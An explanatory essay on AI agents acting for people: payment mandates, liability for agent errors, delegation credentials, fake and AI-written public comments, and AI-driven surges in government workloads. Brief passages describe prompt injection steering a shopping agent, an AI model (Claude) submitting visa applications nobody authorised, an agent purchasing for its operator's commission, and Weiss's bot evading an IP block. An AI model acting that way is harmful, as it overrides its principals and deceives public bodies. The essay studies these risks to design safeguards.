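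AP2 treats every language model in the system as a possible attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. A dishonest seller might use hidden text to steer the agent towards poor shoes, but the limits on the agent's authority should contain the loss.

However, the $200 ceiling applies to each payment. To prevent repeated purchases, the agent's software must not approve a second cart under the same mandate unless a receipt shows that the first one failed. The companies that handle the card may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. If the mandate allowed five shops, she could end up with five $199 orders, totalling $995, if the agent's safeguard failed and nobody else checked. A card company that sees all five payments could prevent this by accepting only the first payment under the mandate.

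AP2 also depends on two other protocols to handle agents' messages and tool use. *Beyond the Mandate*, a 2026 security analysis of AP2, warns that weaknesses in either protocol can affect purchases.

### Visa's protocol, and OpenAI and Stripe's

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to VentureBeat, Visa vets an agent and then gives it a signing key. The agent signs its requests to shops in a format that Electronic Payments International describes as in line with Web Bot Auth. Visa says the agent also sends data that helps the shop recognise the customer, and a signal that it intends to look up or buy a particular product. The shop learns that Visa approved the agent, but the agent itself states what it intends to do, so that statement is weak evidence of what the customer wanted.

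OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol gives shops a checkout that agents can use directly. Payment can use a shared payment token, which Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes as a limited reference to a payment method stored in the agent's Stripe account. The token shows the shop that it can charge that method within set limits. The shop relies mainly on the company that runs the agent for the customer's approval of the order. According to the protocol's website, shops can accept or decline orders by agent or by transaction.

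Of the three, only AP2 is built around a record of the limits the customer set, which a shop can check. It has also had more outside scrutiny. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) notes that earlier security research concentrated on AP2 and x402, a protocol for cryptocurrency payments.

### Adoption up to December 2026

More than 60 companies, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, backed AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, but its public samples still use mock payment providers. Google has since moved work on the standard to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys.

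In April 2026, Fortune (2026) described adoption of agent purchases as "relatively limited". OpenAI shelved its checkout inside ChatGPT earlier in the year, then tried again on 13 November with a wallet for agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, but the wallet is initially available only to US Pro subscribers.

With ChatGPT Wallet, the shopper reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. This creates a record of the purchase she authorised, and the card network issues a token so that neither the agent nor the shop sees her card details (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa*, 2026). OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). When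 they do, the evidence in disputes will get weaker, because a record of general limits shows less about what the shopper authorised than a record of one approved cart.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

The earlier AP2 documentation describes the evidence that would be used in each kind of dispute. If the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the shopper approves the cart, her signed approval records the blue shoes. If the agent buys something outside her signed limits, the card network can compare the limits with the order. This is only guidance, because each network writes its own liability terms, and version 0.2 leaves dispute handling to others.

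A purchase can also meet every written limit and still be wrong. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget but books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised the spending, and the airline and hotel supplied what the agent ordered. Wagman, who founded an AI company, finds no rule for whether the family, the agent's developer, the seller or the payment company should bear the loss.

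American law gives the family little help. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky", and they differ between credit and debit cards. Under the federal debit card rules, a customer who lends her card to a friend is generally liable for anything the friend spends beyond what she allowed, until she tells her bank to stop accepting the friend's payments. Courts might apply the same reasoning to an agent. Or they might treat the agent as her tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's Assistant under a different law, in which case the purchase is hers. Either way, she probably bears the loss unless the seller offers a refund.

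At a banking conference in November 2026, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Wagman would decide in advance who bears the loss, for example by asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. She points to the card industry, which charged losses from certain kinds of fraud to whichever party had not adopted chip cards.

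Her test would often make the agent operator bear the loss, since an agent can easily ask "which weekend?" The test is harder to apply when the customer's instruction was vague or the hotel's description was misleading. Someone also has to impose the result, and Wagman observes that the companies now writing the payment standards would each prefer someone else to bear the loss.

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect customers against mistakes made by their AI agents, as PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers’ AI Agents* reports. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits this protection to US cards and registered agents, and the customer must first try to return the purchase. The agent must also have sent American Express a record of what the customer intended, with proof that the customer approved it, and the purchase must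 differ from that record.

Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* gives the example of a customer who asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one beside a busy street. The customer has a strong claim if the agent's record of the request includes the word "quiet". If the agent recorded only the price and the dates, the wrong booking would still match the record, and American Express could refuse to pay.

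### Agent IDs, delegation tokens and separate channels

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a more general version of these credentials, in which each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, has its own ID. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. An ID on the false tip in Philadelphia might have led the police to the particular test, but it would not have shown whether anyone had authorised the tip.

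*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes credentials that show what a user has authorised an agent to do. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". One token identifies the user and another describes the agent. A third, the delegation token, links the two and specifies what the agent may do. The user could describe the agent's limits in ordinary language, and software would turn them into rules that a website can enforce. A clinic could accept a token for "one check-up in December" but refuse the same agent's request for the patient's medical records.

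In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues also propose separate channels for agent traffic. A benefits office could give agents their own programming interface and keep the web form for people. If an agent operator released a faulty update, the office could slow or close the agents' interface while people kept applying through the form. This works only if agents stay out of the web form, so their interface has to be at least as good as the form. Closing it also cuts off applicants who can't manage the form without an agent.

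In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of AI agents. Its questions include how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action and how systems should handle delegation from a person. Its examples are mostly of agents inside organisations, where an employer already has accounts for its staff and can issue credentials to their software, whereas a public portal receives agents from people it has never dealt with.

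### From a shop to a government form

AP2's designers note that their model could cover more than payments, and they let others define new kinds of mandate. A government portal could use almost the same process as AP2 uses for a purchase with the shopper present. The agent would fill in the form, and the portal would sign the completed form, as a shop signs a cart. The applicant would read the answers in a trusted app and approve them. The portal would accept the form only with a mandate containing a hash that matches it.

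This would have been a serious obstacle to Claude's visa applications, because no traveller existed to approve them. But the State Department would have had to ask everybody for proof of approval. If it had asked only agents, a model could have used the ordinary page and submitted the form as if it were a person.

Open mandates are harder to adapt. A portal's software can check that an applicant authorised her agent to submit one housing benefit claim before 31 January, but not that the agent met a condition such as "answer truthfully". If the agent enters the wrong income, she may be overpaid and have to return the money, and there is no card network to reimburse her as there might be for a card payment.

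Britain's tax authority, HMRC, already uses delegated access for ordinary software. A business owner signs in on HMRC's website and allows her accounting program to send returns for VAT, a sales tax. HMRC then gives the program a token to use instead of her password, so she can withdraw the program's access without changing her password. She has to renew the permission after 18 months.

The token lets the program file returns but does not limit the figures in them. Each return includes a field in which the program states that the user has declared the figures final. HMRC can verify the token, but it relies on the program to report the declaration accurately. An AI agent inside the accounting program could fill in that field without asking the user. To verify that the user approved the figures, HMRC would need something like a closed mandate for each return.

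### Anonymity and the limits of written authority

A credential that names the principal reduces their privacy. AP2 limits this by splitting the information, so that the shop sees the goods and the card companies see the payment. The agent can also hide the parts of a mandate that a shop doesn't need. For example, if a shopper allowed five shops, each can learn that it is on her list without seeing the other four. The agent's operator may still see everything.

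Some submissions need to be anonymous. For example, a tenant may want to report a dangerous building without giving her landlord a way to find her name. If a council requires named credentials only from agents, she can stay anonymous by filling in the form herself, but a blind tenant who relies on an agent cannot. A credential could instead prove that a local resident authorised the report without revealing which one. The council could then limit each resident to a few reports, but it could not ask which staircase is unsafe unless the tenant left an anonymous contact address.

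A more basic difficulty is that people don't write down everything they want. *ADRP*, an individual's proposal to the IETF and not a standard, covers disputes between agents. It separates questions that cryptography can settle from questions about whether the agent did what its principal wanted. Cryptography can show that a patient approved "any Thursday afternoon in December", but not that she meant the 17th or that she has to collect her son at four.

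The patient could write a longer mandate, but she would have to think of the son in advance, and somebody would have to turn "leave time to collect him" into a rule that the clinic's software can check. The more exceptions she adds, the more likely she is to approve the final text without reading it. Wagman suggests including conditions that require the agent to ask first, for example before any non-refundable purchase. These conditions are easier to write than a full list of preferences, because the patient only has to name the decisions she wants to make herself.

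Limits also still let an operator put its own interests first. OpenAI takes no share of wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman warns that an operator paid by sellers would have a conflict of interest that its users can't see. An agent with a $200 limit could buy $199 shoes that earn its operator a commission instead of an equally good pair for $120. The mandate would be valid, and the shopper would have no reason to suspect she had overpaid.

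## Fake and machine-written comments on government rules

Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, let the public comment, and consider the comments. The agency doesn't ask for a delegation credential or any other proof that the person named on a comment agreed to it. In 2017, marketing firms and a college student sent one agency millions of comments under the names of people who had not written them or did not exist. They needed only stock text and simple software. A language model can now word every comment differently, which makes such campaigns harder to spot.

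### The 2017 net neutrality docket

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The docket, the public file for a proposed rule, received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General investigated and concluded in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021).

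About 8.5 million of the fakes came from a campaign for repeal run by Broadband for America, a group funded by the broadband industry. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* puts the group's spending at $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The money went to "lead generators", firms that collect people's details for marketing. The firms were meant to attract people with offers such as discounted children's films and then ask them to join the campaign.

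Instead, they invented much of the consent. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes a small advertising firm that claimed its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment. The firm had actually copied about 1.4 million of the names and addresses from a stolen database posted online, and most of the rest from its own work on an earlier FCC campaign. Another fake comment used the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

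Three other lead generators, responsible for about 5.4 million comments, settled with the Attorney General for $4.4 million, or roughly 80 cents a comment. She found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, but they did want a large number of comments. Law & Crime quotes an email in which an industry executive hoped the FCC's chairman could "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

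Some fake comments supported net neutrality too. A college student in California apparently sent about 7.7 million of them by himself, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Next TV's *FCC: Rulemakings Aren't Opinion Polls* reports that an FCC official agreed at a Senate hearing that about 8 million comments came from fakemailgenerator.com. The student probably sent most of those.

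The FCC voted three to two that December to repeal the rules. The fake comments probably didn't change the outcome, since the agency itself had proposed the repeal and the fake comments from the two sides roughly offset each other.

### How the comments got in

In a letter to the Senate, the FCC (2018) described its comment system, which it had designed to be open. A commenter had to give a name and postal address, but the agency checked neither, and an email address was optional. Since 2016, a programming interface had let software file comments automatically. For this docket, the FCC also accepted spreadsheets full of comments and set no limit on how many anyone could send.

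The bulk channels had a legitimate purpose, because an advocacy group with 50,000 real supporters needs some way to send their comments. They could also have made fraud easier to catch, since the FCC could have asked each bulk sender for its consent records and telephoned a few of the people listed. A CAPTCHA on the web form would not have stopped fake comments submitted in a spreadsheet.

People whose names were used on fake comments had little remedy. The FCC told them that it could delete or change comments only within limits, because it had to respond to every significant issue in the record. It invited them to file another comment stating that the first was not theirs, a compensating action that puts the work on the victim.

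### Weiss's experiment, 2019

Most of the 2017 fakes were easy to recognise afterwards. One campaign of 1.3 million comments built its sentences from lists of interchangeable phrases. A sentence with eight slots and three phrases to choose from in each has 6,561 possible versions, but an analyst who compares them can see the template.

In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss tested whether a language model could avoid leaving such a pattern. In October 2019 the federal agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, was taking comments on Idaho's plan to add work requirements. Weiss trained the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on comments about similar plans in 17 other states. He read about 2,000 of the comments it generated and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant.

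A script on an old laptop then submitted the comments through the web form at random intervals. After 897 comments the website blocked his network address, so the script sent the other 104 through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. When the comment period closed, his bot had written 55.3% of the 1,810 comments.

Weiss also paid 108 people to judge whether each of 20 comments came from a bot or a human. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. They recognised only 31% of the bot's comments and mistook a third of the human comments for the bot's, often because of typos or odd punctuation.

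The test favoured the bot because Weiss had discarded half the output he read, the comments were short, and the judges spent about 13 seconds on each. But current models write longer, more coherent and more varied text than GPT-2, without anyone picking out the best. An agency should assume that its staff can't recognise a well-made AI comment by reading it. They will still notice careless ones, which may make them overconfident.

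Weiss could withdraw his comments because he had planned to and had ended each one with one of ten short tags. On 4 November, the first working day after the comment period, he sent the agency a list of his comments and withdrew them all. The agency agreed to leave them out of its decision. Without his help, it would have had no reliable way to tell which comments to remove.

### Why comments are not votes

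In June 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted Recommendation 2021-1 on mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments in the name of someone who didn't send them. The recommendation, which appears in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), is not binding.

For mass comments, the Conference advises agencies to use software that groups identical texts and to let an organiser send one comment with many signatures. It also advises agencies with their own comment sites to consider a CAPTCHA or similar tool, but this is now the most outdated of these recommendations because AI agents pass most of these tests. Those agencies should also flag or set apart any comment they identify as computer-generated. People who find their names on comments they never sent should be able to have those comments removed or made anonymous,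 even after the deadline.

The recommendation deliberately leaves open whether the number of comments should matter. Richard Pierce, a senior fellow of the Conference, argues in a separate statement that it should not. Courts require agencies to respond to the significant issues that comments raise. If one comment shows that a rule would close a rural hospital, the agency has to address that problem, and 10,000 copies of the comment raise no new issue. The totals also do not measure public opinion, because commenters are not a random sample of the public.

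Pierce blames all three kinds of comment on the mistaken belief that agencies decide by counting comments. A checklist for commenters on Regulations.gov, the site most federal agencies use, is already meant to correct this belief. According to the copy in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Commenter's Checklist*, the process is "not a vote", and one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters. Febrizio (2023) concluded in January of that year that ChatGPT was unlikely to create new problems for federal rulemaking, given the existing safeguards.

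Nina Mendelson, another senior fellow, also writes that rulemaking is not a plebiscite, but she argues in her own statement that ordinary people's views and preferences are still relevant to it. The law allows people to submit "data, views, or arguments", and some rules depend on values, such as how much a nearby accessible toilet matters to the dignity of a wheelchair user. An agency can also learn from the number of comments that it has missed a problem. In the early 2000s the Coast Guard planned zones for live-fire practice in the Great Lakes without seriously seeking the public's views. It considered the plan justified and low-risk, but later abandoned it.

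Mendelson's example of the wheelchair user also shows a weakness in Pierce's answer. An agency that ignores the number of comments still has to care who wrote them, because first-hand experience is evidence. One of Weiss's fake comments was written as if by a social worker with more than 35 years' experience in Idaho, whose clients had no computers or phones. If true, this would be a good reason to doubt a scheme that makes people report their working hours, so a single fake comment like it could mislead even an agency that doesn't count comments.

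### The cost of reading

The agency also cannot tell which comments contain a new argument until someone reads them. Randolph May, who had commented in every FCC proceeding on net neutrality for 15 years, complained that the number of comments often made it nearly impossible to search the 2017 docket for useful evidence.

Software can group identical letters, but AI can word every letter differently. One person spending two minutes on each would need about 17 working weeks to read 20,000 such letters. An agency could have AI sort them, but it would then need to check that the sorting had not hidden a letter raising a unique concern, such as the effect on a rural hospital.

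Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which hears appeals when public bodies refuse to release environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email in April because of the time it took to read them. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that staff had received long AI-written appeals, some inaccurate or irrelevant. One official worried about missing the real point in so much text. Appellants must now use a web form with a word limit or send their appeals by post.

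The office's problem is the length of each appeal. It has seen no sign of automated appeals, and its €50 fee would make it expensive to file them in large numbers. The word limit addresses the length without requiring staff to decide who wrote the text. Some staff worried, though, about applicants who have trouble using a web form.

### The vote on gas heaters in Southern California

Pierce's argument is weaker outside federal agencies, because members of local boards often hold elected office and have reason to care how many voters object. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers much of greater Los Angeles, voted on a plan to charge fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. The fees would have favoured electric models and reduced smog. More than 20,000 emails opposed the plan, while a typical agenda item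 draws five comments or fewer. The board rejected the plan by seven votes to five.

The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns and offers a tool that helps write individual letters instead of a form letter. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which carries a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that nobody has established how the campaign used AI. Planning Magazine blames "AI agents", but the reported facts don't show whether a person or an agent sent each email.

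Whether the senders consented is almost as uncertain. The district's cybersecurity staff wrote to a small sample of them and got five replies. Two people confirmed their emails, and three said they knew nothing about them. Each denial is serious because it suggests that somebody used a resident's name without permission. But even if the five were a random sample, the true share of emails sent without permission could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and people surprised by the question may have been more likely to reply. The district declined to draw a conclusion.

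CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If so, about one in 25 sent a message, a believable response rate. The consultant behind the campaign did not answer questions about who paid for it. In February 2026, advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to CleanTechnica (2026).

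People inside the district told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. One more vote in favour would have produced a tie. But the members were under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty in court, and the consultant counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents.

Similar accusations have followed elsewhere. In October, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported on a group's campaign against rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes around San Francisco. The group claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. An accusation of using AI doesn't establish whether the people named on the comments had agreed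 to them.

### Stolen names, false numbers and honest help

These cases mix three complaints: that someone used a person's name without asking, that someone made a campaign look larger or more spontaneous than it is, and that someone used AI to express a view she really holds. The third is hard to call a wrong. Mendelson points out that companies pay lawyers to write their comments, and everyone still treats the views as the companies' own. A resident who can't afford a lawyer deserves the same treatment when she uses a chatbot.

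No single check sorts these comments correctly:

| Comment | Ask the named person to confirm | Group similar texts | Detect AI writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen name on stock text | Catches it if the message reaches the real person | Catches it | Misses it |
| Invented person, AI-written text | Misses it if the sender controls the mailbox | Probably misses it | May catch it |
| Real supporter of a paid campaign, AI-written text | Lets it through | Probably misses the campaign | May flag it, but doesn't reveal who paid |
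| Resident who used a chatbot on her own | Lets it through | Lets it through | May flag her wrongly |

The best protection against stolen names is to ask people whether they sent the comments filed under their names. An agency could write to a random sample of the postal addresses before it decides on the rule. This would work better than Weiss's suggestion of sending a code to the commenter's email or phone, because a thief can enter his own email address with the victim's name. If most people answered, 200 replies would be enough to estimate the share of false names to within about seven percentage points.

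False numbers need a different remedy, because a campaign can mislead a board even when every name is real and every person agreed. The South Coast board could have required the organiser to state who was paying and how many people it had contacted. It would then have known that 20,000 emails came from an appeal to half a million people. If the board wanted to know what residents thought, it could have learned more from a random survey than from any number of emails.

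The 2021 recommendation defines a comment as computer-generated if software wrote its substance. Few people drafted letters with AI at the time, but the definition now covers much honest correspondence. Free Press, an advocacy group, had already objected to an earlier draft because it might portray genuine mass comments as a disruption. A tenant who struggles with written English might ask an AI agent to tell the board that her landlord chooses the heater and she will pay for it in her rent. An agency following the recommendation might flag her comment or store it separately. The same filter would let through the 1.4 million comments submitted under stolen names in 2017, because no language model wrote them.

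## Surging demand on government services

A public office can receive more requests than it can handle even without an organised campaign like those on net neutrality. If a chatbot can explain the rules for a benefit and write the appeal letter, people who once gave up will apply or appeal. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan) calls this "agentic flooding", which happens when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that puts a service under substantial strain. The paper counts ordinary chatbots as agents, so the term includes letters that AI drafts and a person sends.

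### Finding 84 cases

Schmitz and his co-authors studied the same 13 areas of government, such as health, tax and the courts, in 12 countries. They used a language model with web search to list 2,288 services that might have seen a surge in demand. They then used further model calls to gather and review evidence on most of these services, and a researcher checked the results.

A service counted as a case only if it met three criteria. AI had to make submissions easier in a plausible, specific way, for instance by writing a complaint that people could send online. There had to be evidence of a matching change in demand beyond an upward trend. The government or a reputable outside source also had to have attributed the change to AI. Only 84 services in 11 jurisdictions, fewer than one in twenty, met all three criteria. The third excluded the most services.

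Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources, such as news outlets, did so in the other 26. In 87% of cases, AI made the text easy to produce, and people usually handled the rest of the process by hand. It was not yet evident that agents were navigating government websites and filling in forms on their own, but that may partly reflect what officials can notice. Some letters to German social courts were easy to notice because they ran to more than 4,000 pages. A short form filled in by an agent looks like any other, as the State Department's 20 visa applications did.

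### Can officials tell that AI is the cause?

Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show that AI caused any of these surges or how common the surges are. Only 25 of the cases include figures for volume over time, and some of those figures start rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers argue that if AI weren't the cause, officials in many countries and services would all have to have made the same mistake independently. I find this only partly convincing, because officials read the same news about AI, and an agency that wants a bigger budget or stricter rules has a reason to blame AI.

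Australia's federal freedom of information (FOI) requests, in which people ask agencies to release documents, are one of the 84 cases. In September 2025 the government introduced a bill to charge for them, citing automated requests as one reason. *No bots about it* (Johnson, 2025) reports that officials later admitted to the Senate that they could not identify requests from AI bots, or say whether there were any.

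### The CFPB's complaint figures

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes enough detail to test such an explanation. It takes complaints about financial companies and forwards them to the company, which normally has 15 days to respond. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
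| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

According to the CFPB, the increases "coincide with" language models and AI agents that help bad actors send duplicate and spurious complaints. The timing only partly fits, because complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although the steepest growth came later.

The growth is also concentrated in one subject. In 2025, 88% of complaints were about credit or consumer reporting, mainly the files that companies such as Equifax, Experian and TransUnion keep on people's debts and payments. These complaints have increased more than 37-fold since 2019, while all other complaints combined have increased about fourfold. A chatbot can write a complaint about a mortgage as easily as one about a credit report, so the ease of writing complaints with AI can't explain the difference by itself.

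In June 2026 the CFPB listed several other causes alongside AI tools. Credit repair firms file complaints as part of their business, influencers urge their followers to complain, and new companies try to raise people's credit scores by disputing accurate entries. The list does not include an estimate of how much each cause contributes. The causes probably overlap, since credit repair firms have an incentive to use AI to write their complaints.

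Companies also reported giving non-monetary relief, such as a correction, in 40% of the credit reporting complaints they received, or more than two million in a year. The CFPB found that companies defined relief differently, so this figure is rough. The evidence of fraud is also rough, because a single credit reporting company accounted for more than 90% of the roughly 469,800 complaints that companies returned as suspected fraud.

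The surge did not overwhelm the system for forwarding complaints either. The CFPB forwarded 97% of them within a day, and companies answered more than 99% on time. The agency's capacity to do more than forward complaints is less certain. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports a proposal to cut the complaints team by 40% from its size at the start of 2025. If the cut goes ahead and the remaining staff fall behind, it will be partly responsible.

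### More submissions and longer ones

An office's workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose an office receives 1,000 complaints a month and spends ten minutes on each. Its workload can double in three ways, and a cap of five complaints per sender helps with only one of them:

| | Complaints | Minutes each | Hours without a cap | Hours with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
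| Normal month | 1,000 | 10 | 167 | 167 |
| One firm sends 1,000 more | 2,000 | 10 | 333 | 168 |
| Another 1,000 people send one each | 2,000 | 10 | 333 | 333 |
| The same people send longer letters | 1,000 | 20 | 333 | 333 |

A word limit would help with the longer letters but not with the extra people.

RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes a go-kart track whose lease was under threat because other people wanted the car park it uses. With help from AI, the track's supporters sent the council 3,682 submissions averaging about 94 words each. The operator said the total of 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. At 300 words a page, one of the 4,000-page German court letters would be more than three times as long as all the go-kart submissions combined. A cap of one submission per person would not shorten the court letter, and would reduce the number of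 go-kart submissions only if some supporters had sent more than one.

Schmitz and colleagues found that longer or more complex submissions were a more common problem (76 cases) than a greater number of submissions (50 cases). Both problems occurred in 42 cases, so the number of submissions was the only problem in eight.

### What governments have tried

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 cases, though often with measures as mild as guidance on using AI. They added friction in 14 cases, redesigned part of the service in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21. Schmitz et al. did not measure whether these responses worked. They expect friction to be enough in most cases because it was enough in earlier surges, such as mass comment campaigns.

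**Fees.** Australia's FOI bill would have introduced a fee for each request, which the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected to be A$30 to A$58. The bill would also have banned anonymous requests and let agencies stop work on a request after 40 hours. Schmitz and colleagues list the reintroduced fees among the responses that appear effective, but elsewhere describe them as only under consideration. The fees never took effect, because the government abandoned the bill in March 2026 after strong opposition (InDaily Queensland, *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill*, 2026).

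Agencies can cap how many submissions they accept from each person. Some courts limit how often a "vexatious litigant", a person who keeps filing meritless claims, may sue. The US National Institutes of Health caps the number of grant applications from each researcher. A cap works best when the office already knows who is applying, as a tax authority does when it accepts one return per person a year. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) knows less about who is complaining. The credit reporting companies' trade group asked it to cap complaints per phone number, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. A family or a homeless shelter that shares one phone could reach that cap with honest complaints.

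**Blocking IP addresses.** Japan received 41,421 comments on its energy plan, many with identical phrases opposing new nuclear plants. Schmitz and colleagues report that the authorities blocked submissions by IP address. *アメリカの規則制定手続における大量コメント問題* (Masaki, 2025), a Japanese law journal article on mass comments, describes a narrower measure that officials were still considering, refusing repeated texts from the same address. Either measure would be easy to evade. Weiss's script got past an address block in 2019 by switching to servers in other cities. An address block can also shut out everyone in a library because of one person's submissions.

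Japan's communications ministry also made a simpler change. Some people had been competing on social media to get round receipt numbers for their comments, so the ministry replaced the consecutive numbers with random ones. This removed that incentive without making it harder for anyone to comment.

By June 2026 the CFPB required people opening an online account to verify both an email address and a mobile phone number. This makes it harder to open hundreds of accounts, but it is much weaker than a national digital identity because it doesn't show that the person who controls the phone is the person named in the complaint. An AI agent with access to the account holder's messages could also enter the verification code.

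South Korea's courts receive longer and more complex civil claims through their online system. The authorities introduced a service for checking whether case numbers are real, which helps because language models sometimes cite cases that don't exist. Ireland goes further by limiting the number of words in its form for environmental information appeals. All 13 redesigns in the study were small changes like South Korea's.

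**AI triage.** British councils have used AI to analyse the sentiment of responses to local plans, and Brazil uses it to detect AI-made medical certificates in claims for disability benefit. Most of these tools handle a single step. They can ease both kinds of surge, because software processes a long letter almost as quickly as a short one. However, a planner can learn little from a count of supportive and hostile letters about whether, for example, a road floods. If a detector wrongly flags a real certificate, a sick person may wait longer for their benefit.

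### Whom friction turns away

Economists often assume that people apply when the chance of success times the benefit exceeds the cost of applying, including time (*pB* > *c*). Schmitz and colleagues note that individuals often depart from this rule, but that it describes large groups fairly well.

A columnist in Computer Weekly estimates that an AI agent could write and send an appeal over council tax, Britain's local property tax, for about 12p. If an appeal used to take £40 worth of someone's time and could save £200, it was worth making only when the chance of success was above 20%. At 12p, it is worth making when the chance is above 0.06%. This is why Schmitz et al. expect the worst surges in services such as courts and tax offices, where people can gain a lot but applying used to be hard work.

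Some of the new appeals will be hopeless, but others will come from people with strong claims to small sums. A 90% chance of winning £30 is worth £27 on average, which did not justify £40 of effort but easily justifies spending 12p.

Now suppose the council charges £30 per appeal. The strong claim worth £27 is again not worth making, while a weak claim with a 10% chance of winning £1,000, worth £100 on average, still is. The fee favours large claims over valid ones, and an applicant without a spare £30 can't make either. Refunding the fee to people who win would make the strong small claim worthwhile, since the applicant would lose £30 only one time in ten, but she would still need the money up front.

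Friction other than fees has a similar bias. In a July 2026 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senators Andy Kim and Elizabeth Warren asked the CFPB how people without a mobile phone or email address could complain. They mentioned older, homeless and disabled people, and also asked about housing counsellors and legal aid staff, who can't properly use their own phone numbers for clients. The CFPB says it is preparing guidance for authorised representatives, such as the adult children of ageing parents.

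The CFPB also tells consumers to dispute errors with the credit reporting company first. They must then tick a box to confirm that they did so more than 45 days ago or that the dispute is over. Kim and Warren argue that no law requires consumers to dispute an error before filing a complaint. Consumers reported trying to resolve the problem with the company first in 88% of the credit reporting complaints that companies answered in 2025, though the companies' own figures differ. Someone who is unsure whether her phone call counted as a dispute may give up, while a credit repair firm can tick the box thousands of times.

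If complaints now fall, the CFPB will have less work, but it can't assume that the missing complaints were fraudulent. It could learn more by calling a sample of people who started the form but didn't finish it. To reach them, it would need to ask for contact details on the first page.

Clancy Moore of Transparency International Australia made much the same objection to the FOI bill. LSJ's *Government backs down on FOI law reforms* quotes him welcoming the bill's end because it would have created new barriers for journalists and ordinary people. He added that the existing system was still slow and short of resources.

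### Redesign and its costs

Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare before a surge arrives by checking which services are most exposed, adding digital identity to those services, and finding out which responses the law allows. Many jurisdictions, for example, forbid fees on welfare applications, and laws often restrict automated decisions.

If applicants had reliable digital identities, an office could enforce a cap per person without guessing who is applying from phone numbers or internet addresses. It could also fill in what the government already knows, such as date of birth and earnings, leaving less for applicants to type and for staff to check. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, but the quality varies greatly.

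Identity checks would not solve most of the problems in the study. South Korea has a mandatory digital identity system, but its courts still appear among the cases because the claims they receive have grown more complex. A court can use an identity check to learn who sent a 4,000-page letter, but somebody still has to read it. The checks also don't reduce the work when every new applicant is a real person applying once. They can also end anonymity where people need it, as the ban on anonymous requests in Australia's FOI bill would have done.

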